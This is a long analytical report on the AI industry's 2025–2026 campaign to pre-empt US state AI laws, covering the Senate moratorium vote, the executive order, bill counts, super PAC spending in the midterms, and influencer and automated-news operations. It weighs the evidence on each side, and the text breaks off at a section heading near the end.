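The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents of the moratorium.

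Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who feared the moratorium would block state laws on child safety and privacy, agreed with her colleague Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium.

The near-unanimous vote against the ban makes the idea look less popular than it was. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the industry's aims, attributes the defeat to how the drafters fitted the ban to the budget rules, rather than to widespread dislike of it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating pre-emption language again (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

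### The advertising

Build American AI launched in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC. It is a dark-money group, though its tie to the super PAC was public. It planned to spend eight figures on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. The super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, also promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation" that they accused ideological groups of spreading.

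On 24 November Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, cited "broad public demand" for a uniform approach, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). Ten million dollars is an eight-figure sum, so the two announcements may be about the same money.

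Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit, also spent six figures on advertisements for a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes opposition to state AI safety laws as part of that agenda, but the money also covers campaigning on data centres and competition with China.

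Opponents of broad pre-emption also had money. A nonprofit that wants stronger online protections for children launched in March 2026 with plans to spend at least $10 million, according to The Daily Signal.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It cancelled no state law by itself. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead told officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

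- The attorney general was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- White House advisers were to draft a pre-emption law for Congress, leaving alone state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres and the states' own use of AI.

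Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, the only state law that the order had singled out. The law sought to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. A Justice Department official said such laws "force AI models to produce false results".

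The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline and still had not published its list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared. Colorado's legislators later scaled back the state's AI Act themselves.

By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The number of laws fell by a smaller share, from 121 to 109. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but he found no simple link between the decline and the party in power or the broadband money at stake.

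### A thousand bills

Supporters of pre-emption say that a "patchwork" of state laws makes compliance impossible, and they usually cite the number of AI bills as evidence. Frazier and Thierer counted 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, a few of them federal. In December the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that states had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements".

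The number is real, but a bill creates no rules until it passes. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, reached a similar total in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by counting any bill that was broadly "AI-related". That included bills on study committees, self-driving cars and money for AI education, and even bills that protect people's right to use computing power. It also counted New York's paired bills twice, once for each chamber.

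By November 2025, states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 bills on MultiState's list. Nearly half of these laws restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Only 26 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. These include an Oregon law that bars anything that isn't human from using nursing titles and a California law that requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person. MultiState classed ten of the 26 as rules for developers, and only one of those ten, SB 53, dealt with catastrophic risk. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, by the end of the year.

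Other counts had similar results. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, covers three years of laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, which studies data policy, made its own list in *From Proposal to Passage*. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives MultiState's final figures for the year.

| Count | Years | Bills introduced | Laws passed | Laws affecting private developers or users of AI |
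|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| MultiState, final | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 28 |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | – | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | – | – | 27, in 14 states |

The White House had reason to know that its count of state AI bills was misleading. During the fight over the moratorium, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He estimated that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for developers. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, an official in Trump's science office, had said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. Sacks nevertheless went on to cite 1,200 bills and "fifty states going in fifty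 different directions", as Hayden records.

There is better evidence of a patchwork of state laws than the total number of bills. The number of state bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Some of the laws also differ in ways that matter to a small company. Utah allows mental health chatbots that identify themselves as AI and don't sell users' health information, while Illinois requires therapy to come from a licensed professional. Maine required only disclosure in 2025 but banned therapy chatbots a year later, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up group Engine. A start-up with such a product could still comply, but it would need legal advice and might have to turn away customers in some states.

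Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. By July 2026, only two states, California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), had broad safety laws for developers of the most advanced models. Illinois legislators had passed a third bill of this kind, which also required yearly outside audits.

There is little evidence on the total cost. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* cites a study's estimate that compliance could make up 17% of the cost of building an AI system. That figure covers laws, regulations and ethical standards of every kind, so it doesn't show how much a company would save if all 50 states had the same rules.

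### Would state laws hand the lead to China?

Trump said that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The Senate Commerce Committee also warned, in a paper supporting the moratorium, that America was at "serious risk of ceding its dominance".

To show this, someone would have to estimate how much state laws slow American developers, compare that delay with the American lead, and check whether Chinese developers face delays of their own. The executive order and the White House fact sheet do none of this. Frazier and Thierer argue the case at greater length, but mostly quote politicians who share the worry. They also mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled the stock market (Poynter, 2025). R1 came out months before California enacted SB 53, so that law can't have contributed to its success, but the success does suggest that the American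 lead is small enough for a delay to matter.

Many state laws would also bind Chinese companies. A business that uses a chatbot with customers in Maine must follow Maine's disclosure rule wherever the chatbot comes from. Two of the laws in Hayden's survey restrict foreign AI directly. Kansas prohibits state agencies from using AI controlled by foreign adversaries and names DeepSeek, and Oregon bars foreign-owned AI services from state employees' devices.

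The China argument mainly supports light regulation, and only secondarily uniform regulation. Compliance takes staff and time that a company could spend on research, and a rule that delays releases could be a disadvantage in a close race. But a federal rule would delay them just as long as an equally strict rule from California. The Trump administration itself does not treat speed as decisive. Brennen notes that it has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds.

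### The case for one standard

A single national standard could still be a good idea. Developers usually train a model once and offer it everywhere, so one large state can in effect set rules for people who have no vote there. Big companies can cope with differing rules more easily than start-ups. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, worried about such burdens even as he signed his state's AI law in 2024, and asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach".

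People who want strong rules have further reasons to prefer federal ones. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at a state border, and a federal law would cover developers in states that never pass their own. Cantwell, who led the Democrats' effort against the moratorium, hoped its defeat would let Congress write a "new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Hayden also accepts narrow pre-emption. He favours the approach in a bill by Blackburn that would let states give children and consumers stronger protection than the federal minimum.

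Much therefore depends on whether states may go further than the federal rule, as they could not with cigarette warnings.

### Removal or replacement

The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal safety rules for AI developers. Frazier and Thierer defended blocking the state rules first. They expected older laws, such as consumer protection laws, to cover many harms, and called the details of any new federal rules "secondary" to taking the power away from the states. They offered two earlier moratoriums as models. Congress paused certain internet taxes in 1998 and made the ban permanent in 2016. A pause affecting human spaceflight began in 2004 and lasts until 2028. Both precedents suggest that a "learning period" can last for decades or become permanent.

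The executive order promised a "minimally burdensome" national standard but told officials to act against state laws before one existed. Build American AI's launch message addressed who should regulate but not what the rules should require. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was also vague. It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase quoted in R Street's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. States would keep their general police powers and control over zoning, according to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint*. Leamer called the framework "kind of open-ended" and said this was intentional, to leave room for changes that conservative activists wanted.

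Legislators then began writing replacements. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page House draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

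In September Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. SB 53 doesn't let California block a model, so the bill would be more than a weak substitute for state law on catastrophic risk. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

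Pre-emption can come with real rules, as it does in the two drafts. But the drafts are weak evidence of what the campaign wanted in 2025, because legislators wrote them after two attempts to pre-empt state laws had failed in Congress. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) concluded in June that any pre-emption law would need a bipartisan compromise.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither proposal. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and were due to take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

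## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, some of the investors and executives who wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million to influence who would win seats in Congress in the 2026 elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored one of the first state laws on catastrophic risk from AI.

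### Founders and aims

Leading the Future's main backers at its launch were a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). The founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Brockman gave at least as much. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backed the group. Leading the Future also spends through two smaller super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

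Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, promised to back leaders who would "establish a clear, consistent national framework" and help America win the race against China, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, later said the framework should have "strong and smart guardrails". Neither named a rule the group would accept.

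The cryptocurrency industry provided the model for Leading the Future. Vlasto had advised Fairshake, a super PAC through which crypto companies spent heavily in 2024. The companies helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and supported two new senators who then voted for a major crypto law. Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to Leading the Future, describes the crypto campaign as using whatever political attacks worked best, none of which mentioned crypto.

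### The dispute over OpenAI's role

OpenAI denies that Leading the Future is its super PAC. In its June 2026 post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, the company said that Brockman and his wife Anna had supported the group in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct the group "or have visibility into their operations". A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had given the group no money or other support.

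Obsolete has collected reports linking OpenAI to Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the group with Brockman and a16z's head of government affairs. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in its daily work and had given it no feedback since the launch.

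Brockman told the same magazine that his donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which makes them sound less personal. Then in June, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the group's nonprofit offshoot, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, but OpenAI denied being one.

OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors, and its chief lobbyist helped to start the group. The claim that OpenAI itself donated rests on Leamer's message, and the claim that it still controls the group is mostly inference. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that he understood Lehane could shut the group down, and he invited corrections. Nobody offered any, but that is only weak evidence that he was right.

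OpenAI's denial may therefore be accurate and still matter little in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Some OpenAI employees were also uneasy about the relationship and pressed Lehane about it at a meeting in May, according to an article republished by the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

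### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a Democrat, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

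Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

By then Leading the Future had announced its $100 million but had spent little of it on Bores. The advertisements came later, so they cannot explain why the Act became weaker. The threat of them could have contributed, alongside ordinary lobbying, but the timing does not show that it did.

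Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. He wanted federal rules on AI development, chatbots and data centres.

### The Palantir advertisement

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores ran in late 2025 and attacked his support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on it.

In January 2026 Think Big changed the subject and spent $326,000 on a television and digital advertisement about Bores's years at Palantir, which supplies technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State (2026). ICE is deeply unpopular with Manhattan Democrats, and Bores was presenting himself as a strong opponent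 of it.

His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter, which accused it of "false and defamatory statements". Think Big stood by the advertisement.

Part of the claim is true. Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, when he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He says he worked for other agencies and never on the ICE contract, according to a separate City & State article (2026). The Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026) summarizes a CNN report that he quit over the company's ICE contracts.

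If Bores's account is right, the advertisement's phrase "building and selling" is wrong, because he did neither for ICE. The best defence of the advertisement is that he helped to lead Palantir's federal business and so shares responsibility for what the company sold to federal agencies. Voters could reasonably care about that, but the phrase is a claim about his own work. After the letter, Think Big at least knew that he disputed the claim, and it would have needed evidence that he worked on the contract to justify repeating it in those words.

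The advertisement attacked ICE's suppliers, yet Lonsdale, who was helping to pay for it, co-founded one of them, Palantir, as well as the super PAC. He, Brockman and a16z are also major donors to President Trump. Leading the Future disclosed its large donors in federal filings, but viewers who saw only the name Think Big would have had to look them up. Many of them would probably have taken the advertisement differently if they had known about Lonsdale's role.

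Even if the claim about Bores was false, it did not cast doubt on AI risk. A voter could have believed it and still thought that AI was dangerous and the RAISE Act was a good law. Unlike the tobacco companies, which wanted smokers to think the science was unsettled, Think Big wanted Democrats to vote for someone else, and ICE was a better subject for that than AI.

The group's choice of subject also has an innocent explanation, which is that political consultants of every kind advertise on what voters care about. AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups also ran television advertisements and sent out fliers that only occasionally dealt with those technologies, according to Fortune (2026).

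### $27 million for one seat

Bores also had rich supporters. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson founded Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, to counter Leading the Future. He planned to spend $50 million in 2026. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs and received $20 million from Anthropic early in the year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

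Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even with that condition, the gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

Rogelberg reports that groups favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million trying to defeat him. Other counts of the support for Bores are lower, partly because Rogelberg's total includes groups besides Public First. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First, and Sledge reports $21.3 million from Public First and Leading the Future together, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. On any of these counts, more AI money was spent for Bores, who wanted regulation, than against him.

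Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. He told supporters that he would not take his cues from either AI company on protecting children, jobs or the environment, and he pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Both networks had earlier shared polls with Transformer that suggested their own advertisements were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's. After the vote, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Adam Kovacevich,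 who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thought supporters of regulation were making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in an article republished by Encode AI.

The result doesn't show which of them is right. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to support him. The attacks probably made Bores better known, but he also had millions of dollars in friendly advertising, and nobody can say how he would have done without the attacks or the advertising.

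Public First was less open in Colorado, where it supported the Democrat Manny Rutinel by sending $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before Rutinel won his primary, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. Voters who saw the fund's advertisements had no way to know that the money came from an AI group. This is a clearer case of hidden sponsorship than the Palantir advertisement.

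Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog's complaint alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The November results

Most of the candidates the two networks backed in primaries won. By one summer count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First's candidates had won 10 of their 11 races, all but Bores's. These figures come from a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

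A group can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Early in the year, Irwin's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First put money where it might make a difference. Public First may have tipped at least one close race. According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), it spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who led her primary by little more than 1,000 votes.

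After New York, both networks spent less. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to Sledge. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive race, but the Republican it backed, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The table shows results from several closer races, mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The higher figure for South Carolina is from Stan.

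| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Rutinel |
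| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Republicans lost four of these five races, whichever side of the AI dispute had supported them. Democrats did well across the country, so party explains the results at least as well as AI money does. Public First, which had backed one of the losing candidates, called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

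### Were legislators deterred?

A super PAC can lose elections and still get what it wants if it deters other politicians from regulating AI. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". As he described it, Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

Carson evidently believed the threat was working on some people. He told NOTUS that Public First wanted candidates to know they could engage with AI policy without fearing that "the Death Star" would turn up at their door.

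Deterring legislators would be a more efficient way to stop a law than spreading doubt, because the group would not have to change any voter's mind. It is also much harder to detect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record of the decision, and one who drops a bill out of fear has a strong reason to give another explanation.

Several politicians were not deterred, including Lasher and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House pressed to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, won, and promised to keep working on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

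By the autumn some candidates were attacking opponents for receiving the industry's money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked Buckhout for her super PAC support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count covers much more than AI risk. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Still, paying to criticise the industry on television suggests that these candidates were not frightened of it.

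These examples are a biased sample, since politicians who speak out are the ones least likely to have been frightened. They show that the threat did not silence everyone, but not how many others kept quiet. A researcher could estimate that number better by comparing legislators' plans before August 2025 with the bills they later introduced, or by interviewing staff who would speak anonymously.

The threat may now be weaker. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers have less to fear now that the PACs have lost most of their expensive races. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, and every House seat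 will be up for election again in 2028.

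## Paid influencers and an automated news site

Leading the Future's television advertisements carried the name of a registered political committee. But in 2026, investigators also found messages about AI that a political group or its contractors had apparently arranged, though they looked like a mother's own opinion or an ordinary news report.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed one such operation in WIRED in May. Most of the other findings come from The Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog that investigates AI companies and publishes the results as Model Republic. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls it an AI safety nonprofit. The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, is a party to the dispute, since he says the political network he investigates has used an anonymous account to attack him. Readers therefore have reason to check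 his inferences about who paid, and they can check much of the evidence because it consists of public posts and the code of public websites.

### Build American AI's influencers

In April 2026, the marketing agency SM4 began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*. Its client was Build American AI, the dark-money group tied to Leading the Future. SM4 wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, particularly those making "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. Lorenz, who specialises in influencers and politics, also received an offer but wrote about the campaign instead.

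IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's findings. In the campaign's first phase, influencers posted about family routines or personal productivity and praised American AI. One stood in front of an American flag and described how AI helped her in daily life. Later, agencies asked for direct warnings that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and national security. The suggested scripts had creators say this while cooking or looking after children, and one ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

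Some of the early posts carried an advertising label, but the label did not always show that an AI industry group had paid for the post. Some creators declined the work because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

There is strong evidence that Build American AI sponsored the campaign. According to Obsolete, SM4 was running it for the group, and one of the agency's staff said the goal was to shift public debate by presenting Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans. A Republican operative answered Lorenz's request for comment to Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project's press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir as funders in its headline, but the known donors are people connected with the two companies, not the companies themselves.

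The scripts warned about lost jobs and lost privacy, but only as consequences of Chinese AI, although American AI can cause both. This was selective but not false, and China is a real competitor. The videos misled viewers by presenting a political group's message as a creator's personal opinion. A creator could have made the same argument and named the sponsor, but SM4 had picked audiences who might have distrusted the message if they had known its source.

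### The Wire by Acutus

Also in April, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote from a generic address at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He already had a full title for the article and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston.

Johnston concludes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any writers or editors. It described its work as "independent reporting". Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified 69% of them as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

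Detection programs can be wrong, and Johnston relies on Pangram's claim that it almost never mistakes human writing for a machine's. The site's code, which every visitor's browser downloaded, is better evidence. It contained the form the operators used to create articles, with a space for background the AI should use when "writing the story", a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask.

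The site also left its production records open to anyone. An AI reviewer checked each draft for problems with style, quotations and sources, and somebody, presumably a person, then dealt with each problem it flagged. The median time from the first fix to the last was 44 seconds, and the click to publish came a median of 10 seconds later. These figures exclude any time spent reading beforehand, so they do not prove that nobody read the articles. But the operators published 42 of the 94 articles even though the AI reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

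At least one expert took the site for a real publication. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with what he called a group of independent journalists. In February, Chen contacted PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

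Only about 15% of the articles dealt with AI. These criticised Anthropic and both Democratic and Republican states that regulated AI, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. One was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus listed the clients of Sherman's video business and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Sherman's remark was fair to report, but contacting his clients put pressure on his income and had no bearing on whether he was right about AI.

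Much of the rest had nothing to do with AI. More than a third of all the articles read to Johnston like paid advocacy for various interests, including drug makers, the cryptocurrency industry and several Republican Senate candidates. This mixture made him suspect that a public relations firm was behind the site.

### From Acutus to Leading the Future

The links Johnston traced between Acutus and Leading the Future do not include a record of payment. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one and either wrote or shared another. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as a source. Novus's published client list includes the drug makers' trade group, whose cause Acutus had supported, and the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, is a co-founder of Leading the Future.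 Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes a wider network of former Targeted Victory employees who now campaign against AI laws.

The link between Hynes and Acutus is fairly convincing, because almost nobody else had noticed the site and its subjects matched his clients. The evidence for the other connections is weaker. A public relations firm can share a client with a super PAC without working for the super PAC. Johnston prefaced his conclusion with "If I'm right", and Futurism called the connections "not a smoking gun".

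Leading the Future's reply then confirmed part of what Johnston had inferred. The group said it had not been aware of Acutus before his article appeared, and that a "third-party vendor" seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge". According to Obsolete, the group also said it had ended the vendor's engagement. It did not name the vendor or identify which articles the vendor had arranged, and nobody has produced evidence that the group's leaders ordered any of them.

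Others soon described the connection more firmly than Johnston had. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, which goes beyond the evidence, since Leading the Future did not own the site and OpenAI denies funding Leading the Future. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls Acutus a site "backed by massive companies" but concedes that OpenAI and the super PAC may be telling the truth when they distance themselves from it. It says that campaigns run through layers of consultants, so funders can honestly claim they did not know how their money was spent.

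According to Plagiarism Today, Acutus drew almost no traffic and by August had published nothing new since the exposure. A reader who commented on Johnston's article thought the site was deceptive but "largely inconsequential", and believed it had most harmed the people it tricked into giving interviews.

The operators may have wanted AI models as well as people to read Acutus. Johnston found that they had given AI companies' web crawlers generous access and had added a file meant to help language models read the site. They also offered every article free to other publishers. A chatbot that drew on Acutus could have passed its claims to people who had never heard of the site, though there is no evidence that any chatbot did. Acutus was one of many AI-generated news sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 of them by August 2026, up from 277 in June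 2023.

### "John Doomer"

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the argument about AI. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as an extreme critic of AI. According to Lorenz and Johnston, quoted in Obsolete, this account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, called AI supporters "organic drone[s]" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, it answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

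The rifle post is harder to excuse as parody than the one about dryer lint. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman's property. If someone working for its sister organisation wrote the posts, that person supplied an example of the extremism that those associates attributed to the group's critics. Readers who took the account at face value would have been misled about what those critics believe.

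Some reports suggest more certainty than there is about who ran the accounts and on whose instructions. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the funding as a fact in its title, but its text describes the accounts more cautiously as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. People who work for a political group can also post on their own initiative. The Tech Oversight Project adds that Leading the Future's affiliates, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, were almost the only people who spread the network's posts. That suggests that they liked the material and that few others saw it.

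### Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

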